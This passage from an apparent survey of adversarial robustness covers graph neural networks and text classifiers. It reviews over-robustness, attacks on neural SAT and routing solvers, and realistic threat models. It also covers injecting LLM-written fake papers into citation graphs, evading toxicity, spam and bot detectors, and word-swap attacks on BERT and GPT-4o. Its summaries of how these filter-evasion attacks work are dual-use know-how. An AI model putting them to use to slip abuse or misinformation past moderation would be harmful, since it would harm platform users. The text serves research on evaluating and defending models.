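Gosch and colleagues prove a corresponding result for graphs. Their setting is a graph whose nodes all have known labels, plus one new node from the same source. The training objective adds up three quantities:

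$$\text{ordinary error} + \lambda\,\big(\lambda_1 \cdot \text{adversarial error} + \lambda_2 \cdot \text{over-robust error}\big)$$

The last two are the probabilities that an attacker can turn the new node's graph into an adversarial or an over-robust example. The theorem assumes that g is a Bayes classifier and that the set of models under consideration also includes one. Under these assumptions, any model that minimises the objective is a Bayes classifier for any choice of non-negative weights, so gaining robustness does not require giving up accuracy in this setting.

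The proof compares other models with a Bayes classifier, which agrees with g on every graph, apart from ties, and so has no adversarial or over-robust examples. The Bayes classifier also has the lowest possible ordinary error. Any model that disagrees with it on a noticeable share of graphs has a higher ordinary error and can't offset this through the other two terms, which are already zero for the Bayes classifier.

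The theorem is less surprising than it may sound, because it defines perfect robustness as agreement with the most accurate rule. Ordinary error also has to be counted, because a model that always gives the opposite of the Bayes classifier's answer has no adversarial or over-robust examples. Both definitions require the model to classify the original graph correctly.

The theorem also doesn't prove that a GNN can represent the Bayes classifier. *Statistical physics analysis of graph neural networks* (2025) calculates how far a continuous version of the GCN falls short of the best possible accuracy on CSBM graphs, but only for unedited graphs.

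### Puzzles with computable answers

In some problems, the right answer after an edit follows from logic or arithmetic, so g needs no model of how the data arose. Geisler, Sommer and colleagues (2021), in *Generalization of Neural Combinatorial Solvers Through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness*, tested GNNs trained to solve two such problems. They call a set of edits "sound" if the attacker provably knows the right answer after every edit in it.

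The satisfiability problem (SAT) is to decide whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. The formula joins clauses with "and", and each clause joins variables or their negations with "or". For example, "(a or b) and (not-a or c)" is true when a and c are true and b is false. An attacker who knows this solution can add or delete terms as long as each clause keeps at least one term that the solution makes true. The edited formula "(a or not-c) and (c)", for instance, is still satisfiable. If a formula has no solution, the attacker can add clauses, or delete terms without emptying a clause, because neither edit can create a solution.

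The second problem is the travelling salesperson problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. Here an edit changes the right answer, but the attacker can work out the new one. A new city Z belongs between neighbouring stops P and Q if that detour is shorter than the detour between any other pair of cities A and B:

$$d(P,Z) + d(Q,Z) - d(P,Q) \;<\; d(A,Z) + d(B,Z) - d(A,B)$$

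Suppose four cities form a square with sides of 10 km, so the shortest round trip is 40 km. A new city is added 1 km inside the middle of one side. Visiting it between the two cities on that side adds 0.2 km, while visiting it between any other pair of cities would add at least 1.3 km. The attacker therefore knows that the shortest trip is now 40.2 km without solving the problem again.

Geisler and colleagues attacked NeuroSAT, a GNN that reads a formula as a graph linking terms to clauses. An attack that could change 5% of the terms cut its accuracy on satisfiable formulas from 79% to 26% in a single gradient step, while random edits cut it only to 74%. With more steps, accuracy fell below 20%. Unsatisfiable formulas, which have no solution, were harder to attack, and deleting terms fooled the model on about 30% of them. The edits did not make the formulas harder for a conventional solver,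 which took about as long as before on the satisfiable ones and less than a fifth as long on the unsatisfiable ones with deleted terms. On the routing problem, adding five cities made another GNN's trips more than 2% longer than the best ones.

These errors can't be blamed on a changed label, so they are strong evidence that GNNs make real mistakes on small edits. Campi, Gosch and colleagues (2023), in *Expressivity of Graph Neural Networks Through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness*, got similar results when the task was to count small patterns in a graph, such as triangles or loops of four nodes. They recomputed the true count after every edit, and ran a second version of the attack that allowed only edits that left the count unchanged. Their vulnerability score runs from 0, if the attack never succeeds, to 1, if it always does:

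| Model and pattern | Any edits within the budget | Only edits that keep the count |
|---|---|---|
| PPGN, triangles | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| PPGN, loops of four | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| I²-GNN, triangles | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| I²-GNN, loops of four | 0.88 | 0.76 |

Requiring an edited graph to keep its correct label barely protected the models for loops of four, but for triangles it removed half of one model's vulnerability and all of the other's.

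Later work has relaxed the need to know the exact answer. *Adversarial Instance Generation and Robust Training for Neural Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes an attack that lowers some of the costs in a problem, so the best solution can't become more expensive. If a solver's solution does become more expensive, its answer has become worse for no good reason.

### Real graphs have no known recipe

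The main objection to this approach is that nobody knows the probabilities behind a real citation graph, so nobody can compute its Bayes classifier. Gosch and colleagues accept this and argue by analogy. On CSBM graphs with K up to 3, the correct label changed, on average, after no more edits than the node had links. On Cora-ML, they linked each target paper to papers on one other topic until the GCN's prediction changed. For targets with a single link, the prediction typically stayed the same after more than ten added links.

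They conjecture that the predictions that are hardest to change are over-robust. With label propagation added, the GCN changed its prediction after fewer added links, and its accuracy was almost the same, at 86.7% compared with 87.1% without it. The pattern was similar on other citation graphs, and stronger when few papers had known labels. With few known labels, the prediction for a paper with one link stayed the same through more than 40 added links on average, when the links were to the topic that was hardest to switch it to.

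This evidence is suggestive, but it depends on how much a paper's words reveal about its topic. At K = 5, a typical node with three links should keep its label through eleven added links, so a model that keeps the label through those edits is right. Accuracy on unedited graphs can't show whether a model labels edited graphs correctly, because two models can assign the same labels to the unedited graphs and different labels to the edited ones.

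The meaning of "correct" is also disputed. A CSBM draws a node's class first and its links afterwards. Forged links change which class the evidence favours, but not the class the model drew, just as a paper on neural networks is still about neural networks after someone adds four false citations to genetics. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (2018) distinguishes two standards. One compares the prediction with the original input's label, so even a perfect classifier can appear vulnerable. The other compares it with the edited input's own label, so a perfect classifier has no adversarial risk.

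The right standard depends on whether the edit is forged evidence or a real change. Gosch and colleagues give the example of an attacker who takes over a genuine social-media account and tries to stay undetected. The account's correct label has changed, and an over-robust model would miss the change. Research on finding communities in graphs usually assumes that the correct labels stay the same. *Active Learning on Adversarially Corrupted Graphs* (2026) describes the task as recovering the original groups after an adversary has corrupted the generated graph. That paper allows more general corruption than earlier work, and its algorithm must obtain the true labels of some nodes because the corrupted graph alone isn't enough.

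Much recent work on GNNs still doesn't check whether an edit changes a node's correct label. *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving* calls a model robust if its prediction stays the same on every graph within the budget. This definition would count over-robust predictions as successes. Foth and colleagues, with Gosch as joint lead author, also define most of their attacks by an edge budget. *Can LLMs Fool Graph Learning?* (2026) edits both text and links, and argues that its attack is stealthy because changing a few edges can change the homophily of the whole graph only slightly. But in the CSBM example, four added links were enough to change a node's correct label, and four links are less than 0.1% of the edges in Cora.

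A limit based on each node's own number of links comes closer to what Gosch and colleagues ask for. *EvA* (2025), an attack that uses evolutionary search, can limit each node to gaining at most half as many links as it already has. A node with three links could then gain only one, which would not change the correct label in any of the worked cases above.

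## The view that realism means what a real attacker can do

The rules so far are mostly based on comparing the edited input with the original. Gilmer and colleagues instead start by asking what the attacker wants, what they can change and who will look at the result. They argue that a security paper should name at least one real system that fits its answers. The attacker's situation then determines the perturbation set. Some attackers write the input from scratch, so there is no original to compare it with.

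### Five kinds of attacker

Gilmer and colleagues describe five kinds of attacker, who differ in whether they must start from a particular input and in what the finished input has to achieve.

| Kind of attack | Starting point | What the result must achieve | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable change | Given | Nobody can tell it from the original | None found |
| Content-preserving change | Given | The content survives | Illegal streaming of a boxing match |
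| Non-suspicious input | Free choice | A person takes it for a real input | Harmless-sounding audio that gives a voice assistant a command |
| Content-constrained input | Free choice | It delivers some payload | Spam, malware |
| Unconstrained input | Free choice | Nothing beyond fooling the model | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

In the streaming example, the attacker broadcasts a pay-per-view match to people who haven't paid and has to evade a program that looks for copies of the official broadcast. The match has to stay watchable, but it doesn't have to look like the original. Like people who download a pirated document, the viewers don't mind obvious changes such as cropping, a wide border or footage of a television screen. Pirates already make such changes, which are far larger than the usual pixel limits allow.

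Gilmer and colleagues also looked for a real product or service that an attacker could fool only with undetectable changes, and found no compelling example. Subtlety often helps, for instance by delaying discovery, but an attacker who can't manage a subtle change can still try an obvious one. For example, an attacker could knock over a stop sign, which works every time. That is easier than slightly altering the sign to fool a self-driving car, a common scenario in papers on adversarial images.

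It also matters whether the attacker can choose the starting message. A spammer who must deliver one particular message has to keep editing it until it gets through, but one who only needs to deliver some advertisement can write many and send them unedited. If a filter misses 1% of spam, about one message in a hundred gets through. Gilmer and colleagues call this the "test set attack". Many published defences make it easier because they increase the model's errors on ordinary inputs.

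### What spammers and abusive posters need

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) make the same case for text in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?* Someone who posts a hateful message wants it to pass the filter and readers to understand it, and neither goal requires an unnoticeable edit. Of Morris and colleagues' four constraints, this attacker needs to satisfy only the first, keeping the meaning.

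Chen and colleagues therefore treat fooling the filter, keeping the harmful meaning and needing few queries as the attacker's main goals, and small edits and fluent writing as secondary ones. They also assume that the attacker knows nothing about language models and sees only whether the filter accepts a message, not the confidence scores that TextFooler relies on.

Most earlier attacks had been tried on tasks such as sentiment analysis, which have little to do with security. Chen and colleagues assembled Advbench, a collection of ten datasets covering misinformation, fake reviews, toxic posts, spam and sensitive information. They also built ROCKET, a simple attack that imitates what ordinary users do to get past filters, such as breaking up words and adding irrelevant ones. The table compares ROCKET with two of the attacks described earlier, using BERT as the filter. Human judges rated how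 well the successful edits kept the harmful meaning, with 2 as the highest score.

| Attack | Toxic posts: success | Queries | Meaning kept | Product reviews: success | Queries | Meaning kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 10.4% | 78 | 0.87 | 9.0% | 740 | 1.71 |
| BERT-Attack | 56.8% | 139 | 0.35 | 43.0% | 1,625 | 0.45 |
| ROCKET | 72.4% | 19 | 1.98 | 38.7% | 219 | 1.78 |

BERT-Attack's success rates are misleading, because most of its edits destroyed the message the filter was meant to catch. ROCKET nearly always kept the meaning of toxic posts and needed far fewer queries. On spam, though, the best success rate was only 2.2% on one collection of emails and 6.5% on the other, so testing under realistic rules can also show that a model is hard to fool.

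Chen and colleagues accept that fluency still matters for spam and fake news, which work better when they look natural. They give it up only when it conflicts with the more important goals. Fluency should also matter for fake reviews, since shoppers have to believe them. ROCKET's results are therefore more convincing for abuse than for reviews.

*From Hero to Zéroe* (2020) called synonym swaps and paraphrases implausible in spam or social media posts. In *Perturbations in the Wild*, Le, Lee and colleagues built an attack from misspellings that people had used, extracting more than 600,000 altered spellings from online text instead of inventing rules for misspelling words.

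A real attacker may also have a limited number of tries. *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (2024) cites 10 to 100 a day as typical for social media sites. At 100 a day, the 1,134 queries that TextFooler needed for an average IMDB review would take more than eleven days. The limit can also change which attack performs best. In the 2024 experiments, a method called TREPAT clearly led at 10 to 100 queries per text. BeamAttack, designed for unlimited queries, showed an advantage only at about 250.

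*Q-FAKER* (2025) goes further by making no queries to the target. It uses four of the five Advbench tasks, a sign that researchers have taken up the benchmark. But it still measures the quality of its edits by sentence similarity, perplexity and grammatical errors, though Chen and colleagues had put the last two among the attacker's secondary goals.

### Adding nodes to a graph

An outsider can rarely change the links already in a graph. Someone who wants to mislead a classifier of scientific papers can post a new paper and cite whatever they like, but they can't delete citations from other people's papers. On a social network, an attacker can open accounts and follow people, but can't make two strangers follow each other.

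A graph injection attack builds these limits into the perturbation set. If the new nodes come after the old ones, the edited graph is:

$$A' = \begin{bmatrix} A & A_{\text{new}} \\ A_{\text{new}}^{\top} & 0 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad X' = \begin{bmatrix} X \\ X_{\text{new}} \end{bmatrix}$$

The original links A and features X don't change. The attacker chooses only the links between new and old nodes, A_new, and the new nodes' features, X_new. The zero means that new nodes don't link to each other, although some versions of the attack allow such links.

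A new paper can affect an old one because a GCN usually treats a citation as a link in both directions. In the five-paper graph, suppose the attacker posts a paper that contains only the word "gene" and cites c. The GCN's probability that c is about neural networks falls from 0.58 to 0.47, so its prediction changes to genetics. Adding the link between c and d had almost the same effect, but the attacker would have needed to control one of those two papers.

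Attackers usually face three further limits:

$$N_{\text{new}} \le \Delta, \qquad d_u \le b \ \text{ for every new node } u, \qquad x_{\min} \le X_{\text{new}} \le x_{\max}$$

They cap the number of new nodes and the number of links per new node, and they keep each new node's features within the range found in the original data. Without the last limit, the attacker could give the new paper a value of 10 for "gene", although a word can only be present or absent. The probability for c would then fall to 0.04.

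Injection rules out changes that the attacker lacks permission to make, but an attack with a large budget can still be unrealistic. *Intruding with Words* (Lei, Hu and colleagues, 2024) lets the attacker add 60 papers to Cora with up to 20 links each. That is only 2.2% more papers, but it allows up to 1,200 new links, which is 22.7% of the existing number and more than four times the 271 edits in a 5% budget. A paper with 20 links would also stand out, since a typical paper in Cora has about four.

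### Fake papers that people can read

Injection attacks often choose the new nodes' features directly, as lists of numbers. But on a text-attributed graph, such as a citation network, the attacker publishes text and the defender turns it into numbers. Lei and colleagues point out that the best numbers for an attack may not match any readable text. They may even have the wrong form. For example, if the defender records which words appear in each paper, most entries are zero, so a new paper with a nonzero value in every entry is easy to spot.

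In the experiments, the attacker could see the whole graph and all the labels outside the test set, but not the defender's model, which the defender had already trained on clean data. The experiments turned each paper's text into features either by recording which of 500 common words it contains or by using GTR, a language model that represents any text as a unit-length vector.

They first tried choosing harmful GTR vectors and converting them back into text with a model trained to do so. The resulting text had vectors quite unlike the intended ones, with an average cosine similarity of only 0.14 on Cora. This happened because the usual limit on features allows any point in a large box, whereas GTR vectors all lie on the surface of a sphere, and readable text covers only a small part of that surface. Rewarding new nodes for resembling their neighbours raised the similarity to 0.67 and cut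 the GCN's accuracy on Cora to about 66%, but the text was still incoherent.

They then asked GPT-3.5 to write the fake papers. Different prompts asked for papers unlike their future neighbours, papers on unrelated subjects such as sport or history, and papers that mixed all the topics in the graph. The text was readable, but the attack became much weaker. The table gives the GCN's accuracy under the most damaging version of each attack:

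| Dataset | No attack | Features set directly | Readable text from prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 87.2% | 31.1% | 80.8% |
| CiteSeer | 75.9% | 21.5% | 70.8% |
| PubMed | 87.9% | 38.3% | 75.4% |

On Cora, requiring the attacker to publish readable text reduced the damage by almost nine-tenths. Some of that reduction may be due to GPT-3.5 and the simple prompts, since the model received no feedback on whether the papers it wrote would fool a classifier.

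### A compromise based on words

Lei and colleagues' third attack uses word features because their meaning is obvious. The attacker first works out which words a fake paper should contain, then asks a language model to write a title and abstract that include them. If the attacker runs the language model themselves, they can also block words that would weaken the attack. This makes converting the features into text much more reliable.

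A defence that deletes links between dissimilar papers does little to limit the choice of words. Suppose the target contains k of the vocabulary words, and the fake paper contains m, of which a also appear in the target. Their cosine similarity is a/√(mk). If the defence requires a similarity of at least c, the number of words the attacker can take from other topics is:

$$b_{\max} = \big\lfloor m - c\sqrt{mk} \big\rfloor$$

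The average Cora paper contains about 30 of the 500 words. If the target and the fake paper each contain 30, and the cutoff is 0.1, as in Lei and colleagues' experiments, the two need to share only three words. The fake paper's other 27 words can all be typical of the wrong topic.

A simpler version of Nettack's word test also had little effect. It bans any pair of words that has never appeared together in a paper, but with this vocabulary, 97% of word pairs on Cora and nearly all on PubMed had already appeared together.

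Readability was a more serious limit. When Lei and colleagues gave the language model more words to include, it left more of them out. On Cora and CiteSeer, the attack was strongest with about 50 words and weakened beyond that. Requiring the paper to belong to one of the graph's topics also weakened the attack.

Even so, the attack cut a GCN's accuracy on Cora to about 48%. This isn't directly comparable with the 31% for features set directly, because that experiment used GTR. The damage also depended on the defender using the word features that the attacker expected:

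| Defender's model on Cora | No attack | Word-based attack |
|---|---|---|
| GCN with word features | 86.5% | about 48% |
| GCN with GTR features | 87.2% | about 78% |
| Language model that reads the paper and its neighbours | 78.6% | 74.8% |
| Language model that reads only the paper | 67.9% | 67.9% |

The last model is immune because it looks only at the paper it is classifying, and the attacker can't change existing papers. Ignoring the neighbours lowers accuracy a lot on Cora but not at all on PubMed, where the language model scored 89.8% with or without them. That is higher than the GCN's score before any attack. These scores may be too high, however. *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?* warns that language models have probably seen Cora and PubMed, including the correct labels, during training.

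On Cora, switching to GTR features was the better defence, because the GCN using them was more accurate than either language model both before and after the attack. The switch works because the attacker has to publish the fake papers before knowing how the defender will process them. Gilmer and colleagues note that moving second gives a defender a significant advantage.

### Stronger text and tighter limits

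A year later, *Navigating the Black Box* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2025) showed that a language model could write much more effective text, even for an attacker who knew less. The attacker has labels for only a few nodes, none of which the defender used for training, and gives each new node a single link. The attack generates several texts on the graph's general subject, then picks the one least similar to the target and its important neighbours.

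They tested it on two Amazon product graphs, one of history books and one of fitness equipment. The table gives success rates against a GCN. The "unguided" attack prompts a language model for any text on the right subject.

| Products | Attack | 5 new nodes | 10 new nodes | 20 new nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness | Lei and colleagues | 8.5% | 10.4% | 10.4% |
| Fitness | Unguided | 32.9% | 37.4% | 42.3% |
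| Fitness | Lyu and colleagues | 73.2% | 85.8% | 91.1% |
| Books | Lei and colleagues | 16.6% | 19.6% | 20.0% |
| Books | Unguided | 25.6% | 30.9% | 36.7% |
| Books | Lyu and colleagues | 25.1% | 33.3% | 36.2% |

Lei and colleagues' attack did badly partly because its edits are chosen using a surrogate model, which the attacker had little data to train. On the book graph, the unguided text did as well as the more careful method. Lyu and colleagues suggest that book descriptions are long enough for a language model to drift far from the target without guidance, whereas the fitness products have only short titles.

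The new nodes are also added only to attack one target. Five to twenty extra links may easily outnumber the real ones, and Gosch and colleagues question whether the correct label stays the same when that happens. When Lyu and colleagues stopped the new nodes from linking to the target, the success rate on fitness products was 32% with five nodes and 44% with ten.

Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *S-GAP*, used a much tighter limit. They attacked graph language models, in which a large language model uses both the text and the structure of the graph. The attacker can't query the target model, and in the injection version may add only one node with at most two links. Across three models and four datasets, this version succeeded on 0.6% to 12.7% of target nodes. When the attacker could instead revise the target node's text and add or remove up to two of its links, the success rates rose to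 23% to 57%.

They also had a separate language model read the texts at both ends of each link and rate the link's plausibility from 1 to 6. On Cora, 67% of the original links scored 5 or 6, as did 69% of those added by S-GAP's injected nodes. For earlier attacks, the figure was below 5%. On a large graph of products, 27% of S-GAP's links scored 5 or 6, compared with 52% of the original links.

When Li and colleagues undid every link change that scored 1 or 2, S-GAP kept at least 85% of its success rate. This attack therefore lost little of its success when its links had to be plausible, but it lost most of it when it was not allowed to edit the target.

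### Bots that edit their own accounts

Whether an attacker has that permission depends on who owns the target. An attacker can't rewrite someone else's paper, but someone who runs a social media bot can change its profile and choose whom it follows. An attack that edits existing nodes may therefore be realistic for a bot but not for a citation network, even with the same budget.

*BOCLOAK* (ICML 2026) studies this case by attacking GNNs that detect bots. It changes links and adds accounts, but its edits must respect the platform's rules and the order of events. An attacker can open a new account today but can't give it a history of conversations from last year. Cora has no such constraints, and attacks on it usually treat the graph as a single snapshot.

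The method uses optimal transport, which measures how much one distribution must change to become another. It compares how humans and bots behave over time and among their neighbours to find a small number of plausible link changes. In tests on three datasets, five detectors and three defences, its success rates were up to 80.13% higher than those of four leading attacks under the same constraints, and it used 99.80% less GPU memory. The first figure is a best case, and the older attacks weren't designed for these constraints. The results show that an attack may perform poorly under realistic constraints only because it is badly suited to them, but they don't show that bots can usually evade detection.

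### The case for assuming a stronger attacker

The main worry about defining robustness by what attackers can do today is that a defender who assumes a limited attacker may be surprised by a better one. In 2024, someone could have read that prompted text lowered a GCN's accuracy on Cora only from 87% to 81%, and concluded that readable fake papers were a minor threat. A year later, Lyu and colleagues' attack on the fitness products succeeded at least eight times as often as the best method from the earlier paper.

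For this reason, some researchers deliberately give the attacker more knowledge than a real one would have. *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?* assumes that the attacker knows the entire graph. The paper acknowledges that partial knowledge usually makes attacks weaker, but it uses the stronger attack because its purpose is to test the models. As with edit budgets, a model that resists the stronger attacker also resists the weaker one.

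But this works only if the assumed attacker can do everything the real one can, which the usual worst-case rules don't guarantee. Gilmer and colleagues tested the best defence then available for images of handwritten digits, which had withstood many attempts to break it with small pixel changes. When they let an attacker change the background freely while keeping the digit readable, the defence failed on every image. Drawing a random line across the image also worked, typically after six tries.

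Graphs have the same problem. A budget of edge changes among existing nodes includes many edits that an outsider could never make, such as deleting other people's citations, but it doesn't include adding nodes. A defence that resists every edit in that budget could still fail against an attacker who adds a node by opening an account. Likewise, a certificate covers node injection only if its perturbation set includes new nodes.

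Preparing for a stronger attacker can also do harm, since many defences make more mistakes on ordinary inputs. Gilmer and colleagues generally count that as a loss of security, because of the test set attack. Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, disagrees in a separate passage. He argues that the total number of errors matters less to security than whether an attacker can easily find them, repeat them and use them against other models. He would weigh accuracy with and without an attacker by how often attacks are likely to occur. In an example with images, one defence was worth its lower accuracy on ordinary inputs only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time.

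## Do attacks still work when the constraints are enforced strictly?

In tests by Morris and colleagues, TextFooler changed BERT's answer on 85.0% of IMDB film reviews and 93.2% of Yelp business reviews. These rates count every edit that passed the attack's own checks, whether or not a reader would accept it. For text, researchers can check this by asking readers.

### Asking readers whether the meaning survived

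Earlier studies often asked people how "similar" the original and edited texts were. Morris and colleagues thought this wording made the attacks look better than they were, because people tend to call two sentences similar when they share most of their words, even if their meanings differ. They instead showed readers both versions with the differences highlighted, and asked how strongly they agreed that the changes preserved the original meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They proposed that an edit should count as preserving meaning only if its ratings average at least 4 ("agree").

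Ten people rated each of 100 successful edits for every combination of attack and dataset. TextFooler's edits averaged 3.28, and those from the genetic attack by Alzantot and colleagues averaged 2.70. The raters were therefore unsure about TextFooler's edits and leaned towards rejecting the genetic attack's. In one review, TextFooler changed "hardly memorable" to "just memorable". In another, a "surprisingly romantic ride" became a "surprisingly sappy motorbike".

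Many of the edits were also ungrammatical. An automatic grammar checker found more errors after the edit than before it in 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of the genetic attack's. Some were errors people almost never make. Phrases like "we wanting" appeared 3 times in the originals and 112 times in the edited texts. Readers shown a mix of real and edited sentences from MR flagged 57% of the edited ones as computer-altered, compared with 19% of the real ones.

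### A stricter TextFooler

Morris and colleagues then used human ratings to set the attack's thresholds. They showed people pairs of words and asked whether replacing one with the other generally preserves a sentence's meaning. Based on the answers, they raised the minimum cosine similarity between swapped words from 0.5 to 0.9. With that limit in place, they generated edits at five levels of sentence similarity and asked people to rate them. They set the sentence threshold at 0.98, where raters agreed on average that the edits preserved the meaning. They also rejected any edit that added a grammatical error.

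The stricter attack's edits averaged 4.06 on IMDB and 4.18 on MR. On Yelp they averaged 3.94, just short of the proposed standard. Readers could still tell real MR sentences from edited ones 58.8% of the time, down from 69.2%, when guessing would give 50%. The table gives the attack success rates against BERT, including what happened when Morris and colleagues removed one of the new rules and kept the other two:

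| Dataset | TextFooler | Strict version | Without the word limit | Without the sentence limit | Without the grammar checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 85.0% | 13.9% | 87.1% | 45.0% | 15.0% |
| Yelp | 93.2% | 5.3% | 74.6% | 22.9% | 5.8% |
| MR | 86.6% | 10.6% | 52.9% | 28.7% | 11.6% |

On two collections of textual-entailment pairs, success fell from about 95% to between 7% and 15%.

The limit on word similarity reduced the attack's success the most. Removing it restored TextFooler's full success rate on IMDB, even though the edited reviews still had to be 98% similar to the originals according to the sentence encoder. That similarity score probably changes very little when a few words in a long review are replaced. The grammar checker made almost no difference once the other two limits were in place, presumably because close synonyms rarely break the grammar.

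A better search method did not restore the success rate that attacks lost under the strict constraints. With these constraints, the genetic search succeeded on 12.0% of MR texts and TextFooler's search on 10.6%, even though the genetic search used about 160 times as many queries. Jin and colleagues had reported a higher success rate for TextFooler than Alzantot and colleagues had for the genetic attack, but that difference came from TextFooler's looser constraints.

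These results show that most of TextFooler's successes depended on edits that the stricter rules exclude. BERT could still be vulnerable to rewording that the strict attack doesn't try, because the attack only swaps single words and its thresholds probably reject some edits that readers would accept. Morris and colleagues concluded that models are fairly robust to synonym swaps that preserve meaning and grammar, but left open how robust they are to careful paraphrases.

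They also tested whether stricter constraints produce better training data. From the 9,595 training sentences in MR, TextFooler produced 7,382 adversarial examples and the strict version produced 825. They added each set to a copy of the training data, trained BERT five times on each, and attacked the resulting models. Neither set changed robustness significantly. TextFooler's examples slightly lowered accuracy on ordinary test sentences, while the strict examples slightly raised it.

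Jin and colleagues reported that adversarial training improves robustness. Morris and colleagues suggest that Jin's group may have trained only one model per training set, because robustness varied a lot between training runs. The new test can't separate the effect of the examples' quality from the effect of their number, because the set made under loose constraints was nine times as large as the strict one.

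### Nine attacks and 378 readers

Morris and colleagues examined two attacks, while *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) compared nine, using 378 participants and more than 3,000 film and business reviews of at most 50 words each. Participants first judged original and edited reviews separately, without knowing which were which. They labelled each review positive or negative, rated how clear it was, and guessed whether a computer had altered it. Later they saw edited reviews next to the originals and rated how well the edits preserved the meaning, from 1 ("no") to 4 ("yes").

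Participants correctly labeled 71.9% of the edited reviews and 88.8% of the originals, so the edits lowered accuracy by about 17 percentage points. They flagged 60.3% of the edited reviews as computer-altered, compared with 21.4% of the originals. Even when they didn't know how many words had changed, they found 45% of the altered words in the reviews they suspected.

The attacks differed widely. In the table, PSO, FGA and IGA are evolutionary searches, and FGA is a faster version of Alzantot and colleagues' attack. PWWS and Kuleshov replace words greedily, as TextFooler does.

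| Attack | Correct label | Flagged as altered | Clarity (1–4) | Meaning kept (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 2.64 | 1.70 |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% | 2.88 | 1.70 |
| PSO | 63.5% | 68.5% | 2.34 | 1.99 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% | 2.40 | 2.07 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% | 2.26 | 2.09 |
| FGA | 84.2% | 46.5% | 3.06 | 2.67 |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.72 | 2.47 |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 63.9% | 2.71 | 2.09 |
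| IGA | 87.5% | 59.1% | 2.70 | 2.58 |
| Original reviews | 88.8% | 21.4% | 3.44 | – |

BAE and CLARE, which use a masked language model to choose replacements, produced fairly clear edits, but readers gave the edited reviews their original label only slightly more often than chance. Many of these "successful attacks" probably reversed the review's sentiment, so the classifier's new label was correct.

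Readers labelled TextFooler's edited reviews correctly almost as often as the originals, but rated its preservation of meaning at only 2.47, between "somehow" and "almost". When a task has only two labels, such as whether a reviewer liked a film, an edit can destroy most of what a text says and still pass a test based on the correct label. In an example from Morris and colleagues, TextFooler changed "a neater trick in possession: he makes language sexy" to "a neater trick in property: he assumes language sultry". The reviewer still seems to approve, but the sentence no longer makes sense.

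The number of words changed had no measurable effect on whether readers gave the correct label. But reviews with more changed words were less clear, further in meaning from the originals, and more likely to arouse suspicion. A limit on the number of edits therefore helps keep a text natural, but does little to ensure that readers still label it correctly.

The study deliberately included many heavily edited reviews by sampling evenly across levels of editing, up to 40% of the words, so the overall figure of 60.3% may not reflect the edits these attacks usually produce. FGA and IGA never change more than 20% of the words, which probably helped their scores for meaning and clarity.

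Dyrmishi and colleagues' finding that bad grammar is not linked to suspicion also looks doubtful. Readers apparently flagged 44.6% of reviews with errors and 73.0% of reviews without them. But the questionnaire asked whether a text respects the rules of grammar, so "yes" meant the reader saw no error. If the analysis treated "yes" as meaning that there were errors, the result is reversed and bad grammar does arouse suspicion. That would also explain why CLARE had the most errors when readers saw its reviews alone and the fewest when they compared them with the originals.

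Some attackers need to avoid suspicion more than others. Dyrmishi and colleagues argue that fake news has to look natural to work, but the people who post abuse in Advbench's scenarios only need readers to understand it. Readers may also miss edits in longer documents. *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025) tested altered research papers in a simulated peer review and found that synonym swaps were hard to spot, even for people who knew some papers had been altered.

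### Newer attacks on text

Both reader studies predate attacks that use current language models, but word swaps still have some of the same problems. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) describes an attack that did well on automatic measures in a competition. When people checked a sample of its edits, they judged that 7% kept the original meaning, 63% changed it and 30% were nonsense. Almost all of the sample came from attacks on a model that had been trained to resist them, which may have led to more drastic edits. The paper attributes the changes in meaning mainly to the masked language model, and the nonsense mainly to deleting words.

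A word-swap attack by Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *LBA*, did better. It keeps a running count of which word positions tend to change the classifier's answer, and uses the count to choose where to try new synonyms. Guo and colleagues asked both GPT-4o and ten volunteers to label the edited reviews:

| Dataset | GPT-4o on originals | GPT-4o on edited texts | Volunteers on edited texts |
|---|---|---|---|
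| MR | 91.5% | 66.2% | 70.4% |
| IMDB | 93.3% | 91.9% | 90.6% |

The two checks used different samples, and the attack had more queries for the texts that the volunteers saw. Still, in both checks, long reviews usually kept their original labels after the attack, while single sentences often did not. The volunteers' 70.4% on MR is close to the average that Dyrmishi and colleagues found for short reviews three years earlier.

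Guo and colleagues also attacked GPT-4o, with success rates of 72% on MR and 51% on Yelp. But those edits changed about a fifth of the words, compared with 14% in MR and 8% in Yelp when the target was BERT. They had only the edits against BERT checked to see whether the original labels were still correct, so some of the successful edits against GPT-4o may have changed the right answer.

Attacks that rewrite a whole passage have remained more effective under strict constraints. In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026) asked people and the language model Llama 3.3 to rewrite personal stories to fool a classifier that judges whether a story is true or invented. Each had up to ten attempts and saw the classifier's confidence after each one. The rewrites had to keep the meaning, read naturally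 and stay within 20 words of the original length.

A separate group of 349 people then read short summaries of the original stories and rated how realistically each version followed from its summary. Llama's rewrites did as well as the originals. The human rewrites did worse, so Pfründer and colleagues discarded the 70 with the lowest ratings, almost a quarter of the total. Among the remaining attempts, these were the success rates:

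| Goal | Llama 3.3 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Make an invented story look true | 90.6% | 52.7% |
| Make a true story look invented | 4.2% | 52.2% |

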